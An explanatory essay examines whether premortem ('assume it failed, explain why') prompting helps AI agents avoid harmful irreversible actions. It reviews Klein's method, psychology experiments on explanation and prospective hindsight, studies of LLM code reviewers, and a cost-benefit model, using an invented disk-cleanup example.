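# Prospective hindsight and premortem prompting before an AI agent acts

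## What a premortem is, and how an AI agent would run one before acting

A premortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and then list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it as a counterpart to the medical postmortem, which explains a death too late to help the patient. A premortem relies on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. Companies and public agencies have long used premortems. Language models now run commands and send messages on a user's behalf, and some developers have the model imagine failure before it acts.

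The central instruction in a premortem is "this has failed; explain why". This instruction, called "assumed failure" below, states failure as a fact. The usual alternative is to ask "what could go wrong?", which leaves open whether anything will. The two differ by a few words, and it is not obvious that the difference should matter.

### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007) describes the standard version in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of being "impolitic". Then they take turns reading out one new reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager reviews the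 list for ways to strengthen the plan.

*The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour for the exercise, including three minutes for the writing. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a disaster but not its cause. The team addresses the two or three gravest concerns straight away, leaves the rest for another meeting, and reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott, who learned the method from Klein and uses it at the research organisation MITRE, finishes in under half an hour. She also tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management", which suggests that people give such answers when not told otherwise.

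Assuming failure may help partly because it makes people more willing to speak up. Klein describes a project to give military air-campaign planners advanced algorithms. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours on certain laptops in the field, when users needed quick results. It turned out that the developers already had a powerful shortcut, which they too had been reluctant to mention. In a 2010 interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said the exercise changes what earns respect, so people stop protecting the group's harmony and start competing to find a problem that nobody else has thought of.

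The other explanation is about how people think, so it would apply even to a person working alone. According to the NWS handout, people who ask how a plan might go wrong still assume it will work, which narrows their search without their noticing. Starting from the premise that the plan has failed removes that assumption. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a team of people, since both can be true at once, but it matters a good deal for an AI agent.

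### Agents and their actions

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition and treats individual tool calls as the building blocks of what agents do. An action here is a tool call that changes something outside the model, such as editing a file, placing an order or sending a message. Reading a file is a tool call but not an action, because it changes nothing.

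Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe an agent's run as a stream in which the model writes out some reasoning, makes a tool call, gets an observation back and continues, with the user free to step in. They separate two things that such a run changes. One is the model's own context, the text it is working from, and anyone can roll that back by cutting the text off at an earlier point. The other is the world, which rolls back only in part. They sort tool calls into four classes on this basis:

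- Idempotent calls, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Setting a flag is an example, because the agent can unset it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the outcome acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions allow no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. Deleting unique data without a backup belongs in this class.

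A better model does not make an irreversible action reversible. As Zhai and colleagues put it, a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email. Any protection has to come before the action, which is the argument for running a premortem then.

### A constructed example: the folder of old exports

In an invented example, a user tells an agent that a server's disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one named "old_exports", whose files nobody has modified for a year. About thirty steps earlier, while checking what runs on the server, the agent printed the schedule of automatic jobs, which included a nightly job that reads from old_exports. That line is still in the model's context, but the agent's next command will delete the folder.

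A developer who wants the agent to stop and think could insert a forward question at this point: "You are about to delete old_exports. What could go wrong?" Or the developer could insert an assumed-failure prompt: "It is tomorrow morning. You deleted old_exports, and it was a serious mistake. Explain what happened." Each might draw reasons like these:

| Prompt | A generic reason | A specific reason |
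|---|---|---|
| Forward question | Somebody might still need the files. | The nightly job reads from old_exports and might break. |
| Assumed failure | There was no backup of the data. | The nightly job looked for its input in old_exports, found nothing and sent out an empty report. |

A generic reason would fit almost any action of the same kind. "There was no backup" could apply to any deletion. It may well be true, and even worth acting on, but it gives the agent no grounds for treating this folder differently from the next one. A specific reason depends on the facts of this case, so the agent can check it by printing the schedule again, opening the job's script and seeing which folder the script reads. The reason may still be wrong if, for example, somebody switched the job off in the spring, and the agent can then go ahead with the deletion.

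Both kinds of reason appear in both rows because either wording allows both. The assumed-failure prompt encourages the model to tell a story with a time and a cause, which might lead it to use the facts of the case but might equally lead it to tell a fluent story about a missing backup.

The agent also checks whether it could undo the deletion if it turns out badly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: somebody must have recorded that state in full; the agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to write it back without another person's help; and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup of old_exports that the agent can reach meets the first two conditions. The third fails if the job runs overnight and emails an empty report to customers, because restoring the files does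 not recall the report.

Restoring a file can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second writer changed a file after the agent's edit, and then the whole file was restored from a saved copy. The second writer's changes were lost every time. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its model Claude classified each call from its context and could not always distinguish a real deployment from a test. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them, or 21.5%, irreversible. Those labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed exactly with only about half of the ones he rated. The two percentages need not conflict, since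 one is a share of calls and the other a share of tools, and agents may call the harmless tools far more often.

### What changes when the team is a model

Most of Klein's steps have a counterpart in the disk-space example. The briefing is the context the model already has. The announcement of failure is the inserted prompt, and the private writing is the text the model writes in reply. Revising the plan means dropping the command, changing it, checking something first or asking the user. Only taking turns to share has no counterpart, because the model has nobody to share with.

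That loss matters because, according to the NWS handout, much of the exercise's value comes from the different experiences people bring, and the group knows far more than any one member. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed alongside Klein by McKinsey, gave a related reason for having people write before they talk. When people guess the number of coins in a jar independently, the average improves as guesses are added. If they hear one another's guesses, their errors become correlated and much of that improvement is lost. A developer can ask one model for reasons ten times, but the ten lists come from the same training and context, so they are likely to have the same gaps.

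The agent also has no colleagues who need help to speak up, like the man who knew about the laptops but kept quiet in a meeting. In the disk-space example, the line about the nightly job is in the context, but the model doesn't apply it to the deletion. The social explanation of why premortems work therefore barely applies to an agent. The explanation about thinking might still apply, if a model that has been working towards a deletion also carries on as though the deletion will be fine. A third possible explanation is specific to models. skills.sh's *Premortem* (2026), a short set of instructions for agents, presents the exercise as a way to break Claude's "default agreeableness", its habit of looking for reasons why the user's plan works. This is plausible, but the instructions include no test of it.

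An agent also works faster and acts more often than a team. A team spends up to an hour on a premortem for one plan. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted around 45 seconds, Anthropic reports, though the longest ran for more than 45 minutes. One turn can include many tool calls, and an agent in regular use makes thousands. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a premortem before every call would examine about 124 recoverable calls for each irreversible one. The premortems would also become repetitive, because a list of risks general enough to fit any deletion would be much the same each time.

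Unlike Klein's teams, the agent can check some of the causes it imagines. In one of Klein's sessions, an executive blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project on interest waning after the chief executive retired, which no one in the room could check. The agent can read the job's script in about a second without changing anything.

### Premortems as ready-made instructions

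Developers can use existing premortem skills instead of writing such prompts themselves. A "skill" is a folder of instructions that an agent finds and loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and then published it as an open standard. One premortem skill, *Pre-Mortem* (2026), has 904 installs listed in the skills.sh directory. It has the agent imagine a spectacular failure three months ahead, and it can be used on a plan or a piece of code. SkillForge's *Pre-Mortem Risk Identification* follows Klein's five phases closely and requires the past tense, but the model acts as facilitator and the user writes down the reasons for the failure.

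Product on Purpose's *Premortem* is the most careful of these skills about the limits of its evidence. It has the agent set a date, state as fact that the plan has failed by then, list causes without filtering them, and rank them. For each top cause, the agent must then add an early warning sign, a remedy, an owner and a condition for stopping. The skill's evidence dossier, begun in May 2026, states that all the evidence comes from human subjects and that none of it validates the exercise for use with AI.

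Product on Purpose also advises against a premortem for trivial or fully reversible decisions. This is sensible advice for an agent, but someone or something must first decide which actions qualify, and that decision can be wrong. An agent that mistakes old_exports for disposable clutter will skip a premortem it needed. These skills are also mostly meant for product launches, hires and migrations that run for months, rather than a deletion at step forty of a cleaning job.

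### What would count as success

If a developer adds the assumed-failure prompt to the disk-cleaning agent, the easiest way to check whether it helped is to see if the agent gives more reasons for the failure. The 1989 experiment behind the often-repeated figure of 30 percent also counted reasons. Collins points out in *The premortem* that it didn't assess their quality, although Klein's article says it found a gain in correctly identifying them. An agent could give seven reasons instead of five and still not mention the nightly job.

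Better reasons are harder to measure, because somebody has to judge them or know what actually went wrong. In the example, a better list includes the nightly job, preferably ahead of any remarks about backups and permissions.

An agent may write a good list and still not change its action. It can name the job correctly and delete the folder in its next step. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted would generally not stop the plan but would lead to useful adjustments. A deletion leaves less room for adjustment than a large project does. Moving the folder to another disk would help, but writing a line in a log before deleting it would not.

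Nobody can tell whether the result is better until the next morning, when the disk should have free space and the nightly job should have run. If somebody switched that job off months ago, an agent that changes its plan and leaves the folder alone gains nothing, and the disk may fill up overnight.

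## What assuming failure can and cannot reveal about a risk

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent answers the assumed-failure prompt by saying that the nightly job found its folder empty. That gives a possible reason for the failure, but to decide whether to delete the folder, the agent also needs to know how likely the deletion is to fail.

### The missing factor

In the notation of probability, a premortem asks for P(cause | failure), the probability that a particular cause is responsible, given that the action has failed. The decision depends on the probability that the action fails from that cause, which is a product:

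P(failure from this cause) = P(cause | failure) × P(failure)

The prompt sets the second factor, the probability of failure, to 1 by presenting the failure as a fact. Suppose the agent correctly estimates that if deleting old_exports goes wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that the nightly job is the reason. The agent could write the same premortem whether half of all such deletions go wrong, which makes the chance of breaking the job 30 percent, or only one in a thousand does, which makes it 0.06 percent.

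A prompt that assumes failure produces reasons whether the action is safe or unsafe. A model asked why deleting an empty temporary folder was a serious mistake will come up with something. Evidence of danger must appear more often when there is danger than when there isn't, so getting a list of reasons every time is not evidence of danger. Asking what could go wrong, without assuming that something did, at least lets the model answer "nothing much".

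An item on the agent's list of imagined causes might be evidence about the risk once the agent has checked it, but the existence of the list is not. Deletions that remove a running job's input go wrong far more often than other deletions, so confirming that the nightly job reads from old_exports raises the odds of failure. Confirming that there was no backup hardly raises them, because many deletions that nobody regrets also had no backup. If the agent can't check an item, such as the possibility that somebody would have wanted the files one day, it knows no more about the risk than it did before.

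### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

People don't separate the two factors very well. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) finds that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe the first demonstration of this effect, by Ross and colleagues in 1977. Participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical.

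Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory, and students who also explained the result did not differ from those who only imagined it. In a second experiment, about a college football team, imagining a good season changed predictions of a major bowl invitation but not of the team's record.

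Koehler's review attributes the effect to people temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and asking how well it would account for the evidence. While they do this, they search for and weigh information in ways that favour the hypothesis over its rivals. On this view, any task that has people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it, including the premortem prompt "This has failed; explain why."

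The effect can be large. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters, balanced so that it showed no relationship between taking risks and success in the job. Some students explained why risk-takers might do better, others why they might do worse. Everyone then rated the true relationship on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant none:

| What the students explained | Mean rating |
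|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Two different relationships, one after the other | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining a second relationship removed the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Students who had explained only one relationship also mentioned fewer possibilities when they justified their ratings. They were no less confident in those ratings than the other students, so their confidence gave them no sign that the exercise had influenced them.

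Listing possible failures can also raise confidence. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list ways they might do poorly on a real exam. Four weeks before the exam, listing three ways lowered students' rated likelihood of success from 8.2 to 6.9 on an 11-point scale. Minutes before the exam, students who had to list twelve ways were more confident (8.0) than students who had listed none (7.0). The students struggled to find twelve and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely. A model can produce twelve reasons about as readily as three, so difficulty may well not affect its confidence in this way.

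### Models that look for faults in sound code

A model that has just written a vivid failure story may overestimate the chance of failure, because the story is now part of the context from which it produces its decision. Experiments on students can't settle whether this happens. The closest evidence comes from code review, where researchers know which programs are sound.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same code but varied the prompt, asking them either to verify that the code follows secure-coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. On a set of C and C++ samples, half of them vulnerable, models asked for violations flagged about 20 percentage points more of the vulnerable samples on average, and about 18 points more of the sound ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, detections rose by 17 points and false positives by 23.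 Asking for violations made the models more likely to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable code from sound code, and they often switched their answer to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

Mentioning a possible disaster had much less effect. When Shahriar and colleagues warned models that a missed vulnerability could cause a security breach, detection was about the same as with a neutral prompt. In other prompts, which came closer to assuming failure, they told the models that the code had failed its pre-merge security checks. Seven of the eight models then flagged more of the vulnerable C and C++ samples than when told the code had passed, but they also flagged more of the samples without vulnerabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the differences were 10 and 13 points, respectively. Some of the gap may arise because a reported pass made the models less likely to flag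 code. A failed check would also be evidence of a problem if it had really happened, whereas an imagined failure is not.

Asking for reasons can also bias the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 small programs. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs in one benchmark. When the prompt also told it to explain and fix any fault it found, it rejected 73 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate on the same programs rose from 26 to 36 percent, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4 to 0.6 percent. One smaller model became more lenient when asked only to explain, so the bias isn't always toward rejection, and all of these models are now old.

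The models' reasons for rejecting correct code look a lot like the generic reasons in a poor premortem. Of 4,190 such rejections, 48 percent were based on a claimed logic error, often with no testable example, and another 14 percent on a requirement that the task never stated.

### The reply: a premortem directs checks

Defenders of premortems can answer that the list of reasons for failure is meant to strengthen the plan, not to estimate odds. In one of Klein's sessions, a senior executive blamed a research project's imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager revised the plan to fit the review without anyone needing to know how probable the failure was.

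I think this reply is mostly right, but Klein also says the exercise reduces a "damn-the-torpedoes attitude", and that benefit does depend on how people judge the odds.

 

A push towards pessimism may correct the judgment of a team that is too attached to its plan, but it could just as easily introduce a new error into an agent's judgment, since nobody has shown that the agent was too confident about this deletion.

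The reply also depends on the check happening. In *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan (2007) asked people to explain employee theft at a burger chain. Writing several explanations made people more willing to hold off acting and look for information, but it could also make them feel that they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations. An agent might likewise substitute its list of causes for the check.

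The check helps a great deal when it is done. Jin and Chen ran each fix that a model proposed alongside the original program on a set of tests. They overruled the model's rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections on the first benchmark fell from 55 to 16 percent, while acceptance of buggy programs rose by less than 2 points for any model. However, they could run the benchmark's own tests, and an agent about to delete a folder has nothing as complete. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes a remedy that needs no tests, in which the model first lists what the code has to do and then audits the code against each item. This reduced the tendency to invent defects.

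### How many alarms are real

Even good checks produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions would do serious harm, and that a premortem followed by a check catches 7 of them but also stops 5 percent of the 990 sound actions. About 50 of the 57 alarms are then false, and only 12 percent are real. Most are false because sound actions are 99 times as common as harmful ones, while an alarm is only 14 times as likely on a harmful action as on a sound one.

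If the premortem stopped only 1 percent of the sound actions, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and 41 percent of its alarms would be real. Raising the hit rate can't help nearly as much. Even if the premortem caught all 10 harmful actions, only 17 percent of its alarms would be real if it still stopped 5 percent of the sound ones.

A false rejection rate of 5 percent may be optimistic. After the test-running step, Claude 4.5 Sonnet still rejected 8.7 percent of correct programs on the first benchmark, down from 46 percent. If one program in a hundred were buggy, about 10 percent of its rejections would be justified after that step, up from 2 percent before it.

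A warning system, such as a smoke detector, can be worth having even if few of its alarms are real. Whether it is depends on how much harm a fire would do compared with the trouble of getting up to check each alarm.

### When a premortem pays

A premortem pays for itself when

p × h × c × L > (1 − p) × f × D + k

The left side is the loss the premortem can be expected to prevent, where p is the chance that the action would cause harm, h is the hit rate, c is the chance that the agent then acts correctly, and L is the size of the loss. The right side is the loss the premortem causes, where f is the false-alarm rate, D is the loss from stopping a sound action needlessly, and k is the loss from the deliberation, including the check.

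Keep the figures above, with 5 percent false alarms, and suppose that the agent acts correctly on half of its hits (c = 0.5). The loss then has to exceed about 14D + 286k. The multiplier on k is so large because the agent pays k every time, whereas it pays D only on a false alarm. How common harm is matters just as much:

| Chance of harm (p) | The loss L must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 143D + 2,857k |
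| 1 in 100 | 14D + 286k |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3D + 29k |

In an invented but ordinary case, the deliberation takes 20 seconds and a needless stop takes five minutes of the user's time. At a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the premortem is worthwhile only if the loss is equivalent to more than about two and three-quarter hours of work. Deleting a customer's only copy of a year's data easily exceeds that threshold, while overwriting a file that the agent can restore in a minute falls far below it.

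This rules out a premortem before every action, unless deliberation uses almost no resources and false alarms almost vanish. It favours a premortem before actions that are hard to undo, when harm is not too rare and the agent has some means of checking what it imagines. A method that uses few resources should select those actions, such as a fixed rule that covers deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, because an agent that deliberates about whether to deliberate incurs much of k anyway.

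There is also an upper limit on the losses for which a premortem is the best choice, because the agent could instead ask the user before every action of a given kind. Asking incurs D each time, but it prevents all the harm if the user always spots the problem, which is an optimistic assumption. With the same numbers, asking beats the premortem once the loss exceeds about eleven hours of work, so the premortem is best only for losses between roughly three and eleven hours. If the agent acted correctly on every hit instead of half of them, that range would run from about an hour and a half to a full day.

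## Experiments on explaining events that are assumed to have happened

Whether a premortem is worthwhile depends partly on its hit rate. The usual evidence that assuming failure raises the hit rate is a single figure in Klein's 2007 article, which reports a 30 percent gain from imagining that an event has already occurred. The figure comes from *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins notes that this paper is the only research Klein's article cites.

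### Two changes in one instruction

A premortem differs from the forward question in two ways. It looks back on the event instead of ahead to it, and it treats the failure as certain instead of possible. People tend to merge the two because they usually go together: what has happened is settled and what hasn't is not. But a prompt can change either one alone, as these four versions for the disk-cleaning agent show:

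| | The failure is uncertain | The failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | You will delete old_exports tonight. Why might that be a mistake? | You will delete old_exports tonight, and it will be a mistake. Why? |
| Looking back | You deleted old_exports last night. Why might that have been a mistake? | You deleted old_exports last night, and it was a mistake. Why? |

The forward question is at the top left and the premortem at the bottom right. An experiment that compares only those two might show that the premortem works better, but it can't show why.

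The reason matters to a developer because it determines which prompt to use. If the effect comes from certainty, the crystal ball and "it is tomorrow morning" are unnecessary, and the prompt at the top right would work as well. If it comes from looking back, the developer could use the prompt at the bottom left and avoid telling the model that the deletion failed. The second result would be better, because treating an event as a fact makes people overestimate its probability.

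The rows of the table may differ in control as well as in time and certainty. A 2025 article from the University of Colorado Boulder describes three ways in which the past and future differ: direction, uncertainty and control. Nobody can change what happened last night, so moving down the table also removes the sense that there is still something to be done.

Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, describe a 1973 experiment in which Bavelas varied little except the tense. Bavelas told one group of students that a professor "will take" a six-week sabbatical trip in Europe, and another group that a professor "took" one. Both groups then wrote out the itinerary. The past-tense itineraries were more detailed, while the future-tense ones were shorter, more fanciful and less sensible. Both versions state the trip as a fact, so the difference seems to come from looking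 back. But a professor can still cancel a future trip, so the students may not have considered the two trips equally certain. They were also describing an event, which is a different task from explaining one.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

According to Collins, people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur. The 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied time and certainty separately, as the table does. They report that certainty about the outcome strongly influenced people's explanations, while looking back instead of ahead had little influence. Collins's wording at least mentions certainty, whereas Klein's suggests that looking back caused the increase. An effect of certainty is less convenient for a developer, because certainty also distorts judgments of probability.

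Klein also describes an increase in the "ability to correctly identify" reasons, whereas the original result was an increase in the number of reasons. Judging whether someone has correctly identified a reason requires knowing the true reason, and an imagined event that never took place doesn't have one.

A management textbook from Saylor Academy misstates the finding more seriously. It attributes the 30 percent gain to "imagining what could go wrong with a given decision". That is the forward question, which is much closer to the condition that produced fewer reasons. A reader who followed the textbook would use the less productive method and expect the 30 percent gain from it.

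Suppose someone answers the forward question with ten reasons, two of them specific to the case. A 30 percent gain brings the total to thirteen. If the three extra reasons resemble the first ten, an average of 2.6 of the thirteen will be specific. If the extra reasons are all generic, there will still be two specific ones, and the person will have three more items to check. A higher count therefore doesn't establish that the list contains more specific reasons. It doesn't establish a higher hit rate either, because the nightly job may already have been among the first ten or may be missing from all thirteen.

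The 30 percent figure also covers outcomes in general, not just failures. Klein writes of "future outcomes" and the textbook of "future successes or failures". People may need quite different knowledge to explain why a product sold well than to explain why a deletion broke something, so it would take an experiment on failures to show that people find 30 percent more reasons for failure.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 1989 experiment. Replications of hindsight bias could easily be mistaken for one. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an atlas entry on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study, lists three replications, one successful and two failed. The successful one included a study with 890 participants. Even if the bias is real, it concerns how likely an outcome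 seems, not how many reasons people can give for it.

### Business planners who looked back on success

Rollier and Turner's experiment is the most similar to the 1989 one, and it did grade what people wrote. They recruited 64 professionals with an average of 20 years' business experience. About two thirds worked for a large information-processing company, and the rest were business-school academics who consulted for it. Each participant played a vice president for strategic planning in two sessions of about an hour, one set at a design-software company and the other at a disk-drive manufacturer.

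In each session, the planners read a three-page case and three one-page scenarios for the industry. In one session, they treated the scenarios as the future and wrote down the strategies they would adopt. In the other, they imagined that six years had passed and reconstructed the strategies that had made the company succeed.

The planners wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking ahead, an 11 percent gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They listed about the same number of conditions for the company to monitor either way, 2.5 looking back and 2.6 looking ahead. Rollier and Turner suggest that listing conditions forced people to look ahead again, which removed the benefit.

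Two retired planning executives then rated every plan on 18 questions about how comprehensive, credible and consistent it was. There was no reliable difference on any question. The judges also scored each statement out of ten. The average score didn't change, and the number of statements concrete enough to carry out, not counting vague ones such as "increase market share", didn't change either. The total score rose because there were more statements, and this higher total seems to be what the paper's abstract means when it says the retrospective plans were rated higher overall.

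The planners wrote more, but the judges did not find more usable items. The judges might have missed a small improvement, since their ratings agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.35). Still, this evidence gives no reason to assume that a longer list contains proportionally more good items.

The results were more encouraging when Rollier and Turner split the planners by how often they had used the past tense. The half who used it most improved when looking back, from 59.8 to 63.2 on the sum of the 18 ratings. The other half, 20 of whom never used it, fell from 56.4 to 54.5. They infer that the technique helps people who manage to imagine themselves looking back.

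I'm not convinced. The researchers split the participants into halves after seeing what they wrote, and the frequent users of the past tense were already ahead in the forward session. That half also included more people with doctorates and more outside consultants. The two halves' changes in summed ratings did not differ significantly at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). The judges didn't know which session a plan came from, but a page of past-tense statements would have been a strong hint.

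Unlike the 1989 study, this experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of certainty. The planners who looked back knew that the company had succeeded, while those who looked ahead were hoping it would. The tasks also differed, since looking ahead meant making a plan and looking back meant explaining a result. Rollier and Turner suggest that planners of large computer systems might imagine that a system has already been built and has failed, and they expect this would help the planners think of more problems. Their suggestion is very nearly a premortem and came 15 years before Klein's article, but their experiment tested only successful outcomes.

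Their review also includes a rare case in which looking back changed someone's mind, not just the length of a list. In 1984, Boland gave executives at a large film-lending library invented accounting reports and asked them to treat the reports as the actual results of the past five years. One executive turned against activities he had previously wanted to fund. He said he would have supported them looking forward, but looking back he "didn't like what happened". A premortem is meant to produce this kind of change, though the evidence here is one man's remark in a field study.

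### Typical futures and particular pasts

The organisational theorist Karl Weick offered an early explanation of why looking back might help, which Rollier and Turner summarise. To treat an event as finished, a person has to picture at least one way it came about. Some step along that way is likely to resemble something the person has done before and remind them of that experience. A person can think about a future event without picturing how it would come about, so their idea of it can stay vague.

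Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, tested a related idea: that people imagine future events as more typical of their kind than past ones. A typical beach holiday has palm trees and cocktails. An actual one might include being locked out on the balcony of an 18th-floor hotel room. In four experiments they had people imagine familiar things in the past or the future:

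| What people imagined | What was compared | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting three homeless people (56 students) | How alike the three were, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Ordering pizza three times (73 online respondents) | How alike the three orders were, out of 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 25 everyday activities (76 students) | Share described in abstract terms | 62% | 73% |
| A tropical holiday, which they drew (38 students) | Share of drawings judged the more typical of a pair | 41% | 59% |

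In the third experiment, people chose between an abstract and a concrete description of activities such as "making a list", which could be "getting organized" or "writing things down". They chose the abstract description more often for future activities, and whether the activity was a week or a year away made no reliable difference.

The drawings are the best evidence of the four, because the 21 judges didn't know that the pictures differed in tense. The published t value of 25.3 seems to compare the judges' score of 59 percent with zero instead of the 50 percent expected from guessing. Recalculating it from the reported figures gives about 3.8, which is still well beyond chance. But all the judges saw the same 19 pairs, so a few unusual drawings could have influenced the result.

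If this carries over to failures, people who look ahead would list generic reasons that fit a typical failure, such as having no backup, not telling the customers, or running out of time. People who look back would come closer to what went wrong in the particular case.

It is doubtful that these results carry over to premortems, because most of the people who looked back in these experiments had relevant experience to recall. All but one of the students who drew a holiday had been on a similar one. In a premortem, people explain a failure that hasn't happened, so they have no memory of it. Kane and colleagues didn't test people who imagined a future event as though it were over.

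In their pilot study, students who pictured a past party and students who pictured a future one said they relied on memory about equally (5.1 and 5.3 on a 7-point scale). Those who pictured the future party reported relying far more on imagination (4.4 against 2.0). An invented past would presumably also need plenty of imagination, so it might be as typical as an invented future.

Kane and colleagues also leave open whether tense or uncertainty is responsible. They chose everyday events to keep the difference in uncertainty small, and they cite earlier research in which uncertainty led people to consider more situational details when judging future events. If that holds generally, stating the failure as certain could make the reasons less specific.

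### Doubt and the supply of imagined events

Terpini and D'Argembeau's *Uncertainty Salience Reduces the Accessibility of Episodic Future Thoughts* gives more direct evidence that feeling uncertain reduces how much people can imagine. In the experiment, 87 people thought about what made them feel uncertain in their lives and described those feelings, while another 84 described how they felt when watching a film or series. Everyone then listed events that might happen to them in the coming week, month and year, with one minute for each period. The uncertain group listed 18.9 events on average, and the other group listed 25.1.

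In other words, the group without the doubt listed a third more events. The similarity to the 30 percent figure from 1989 is probably a coincidence, because these people were listing events in their own lives, not reasons for a stated outcome, and their uncertainty was about themselves. Mood may also explain part of the gap. The uncertain group wrote about unpleasant emotions, while almost everyone in the other group described watching films as a pleasure, and earlier research had found that an induced mood makes events that don't match it harder to think of.

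In a second experiment, on how the events came to mind, Terpini and D'Argembeau gave 93 people cue words such as "garden" and "bike" and asked them to come up with five past and five future events. People reported whether each event had come to them directly, which took about four seconds, or after a search, which took about eleven. In the uncertain group, future events came directly less often than past events did, while the other group showed no such difference. Uncertainty didn't increase the time people took to come up with an event, either directly or by searching.

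Terpini and D'Argembeau conclude that doubt mainly blocks access to futures that people have already imagined and stored, which they call "memories of the future". It leaves the ability to construct new ones largely intact. Blocked access therefore doesn't explain well why certainty would help with a new plan, where people mostly need reasons they haven't thought of yet. The explanation better fits someone like Klein's team member who knew about the slow laptops, because he may well have pictured the failure long before anyone asked him to.

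### Different causes, not only more of them

Looking back may also change which causes people name. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992) measured the kinds of cause that people cite for success and failure. In one study, participants imagined themselves or somebody else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. In another, which included a delay, they explained their own results in a real exam. The measures were eight types of cause from psychologist Bernard Weiner's model, which sorts causes by whether they lie within the person, whether they last and whether anyone controls them.

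Earlier findings on time and blame seemed to contradict one another, with some pointing to a shift towards the person's character and others to a shift towards the situation. The 1992 results suggest that the shift is in stability, or how lasting the causes are. In the disk-space example, a lasting cause might be that the server's jobs share folders and nobody keeps a list of which job uses which folder. A passing cause might be that a colleague switched an old job back on yesterday. The agent could check for both, but it would look in different places and need different remedies.

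This study included failures among its outcomes, which makes it more relevant to premortems than the study of planners' successes. Participants were also told the outcome in every time setting, so the study compares looking ahead with looking back within the right-hand column of the table, as the sabbatical experiment did. Together, the two studies suggest that looking back can itself have some effect on what people say, although it had little effect in the 1989 study. They provide no evidence that it increases the number of reasons people give, and neither study checked whether the causes people named were correct.

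### Which explanations could apply to a language model

Explanations that depend on personal memory are the least likely to transfer to an AI agent. According to the summary of a Dartmouth College study released by Olson, people infer their own past better than their own future because they remember only the past. An agent has no comparable life to look back on, and no stock of previously imagined futures that it might lose access to when it feels unsure. The nearest equivalent is the text in its context, such as a plan it wrote at step five or the schedule it printed at step ten. That text stays in the context even if the prompt sounds doubtful, though the prompt's wording could still affect whether the model uses it.

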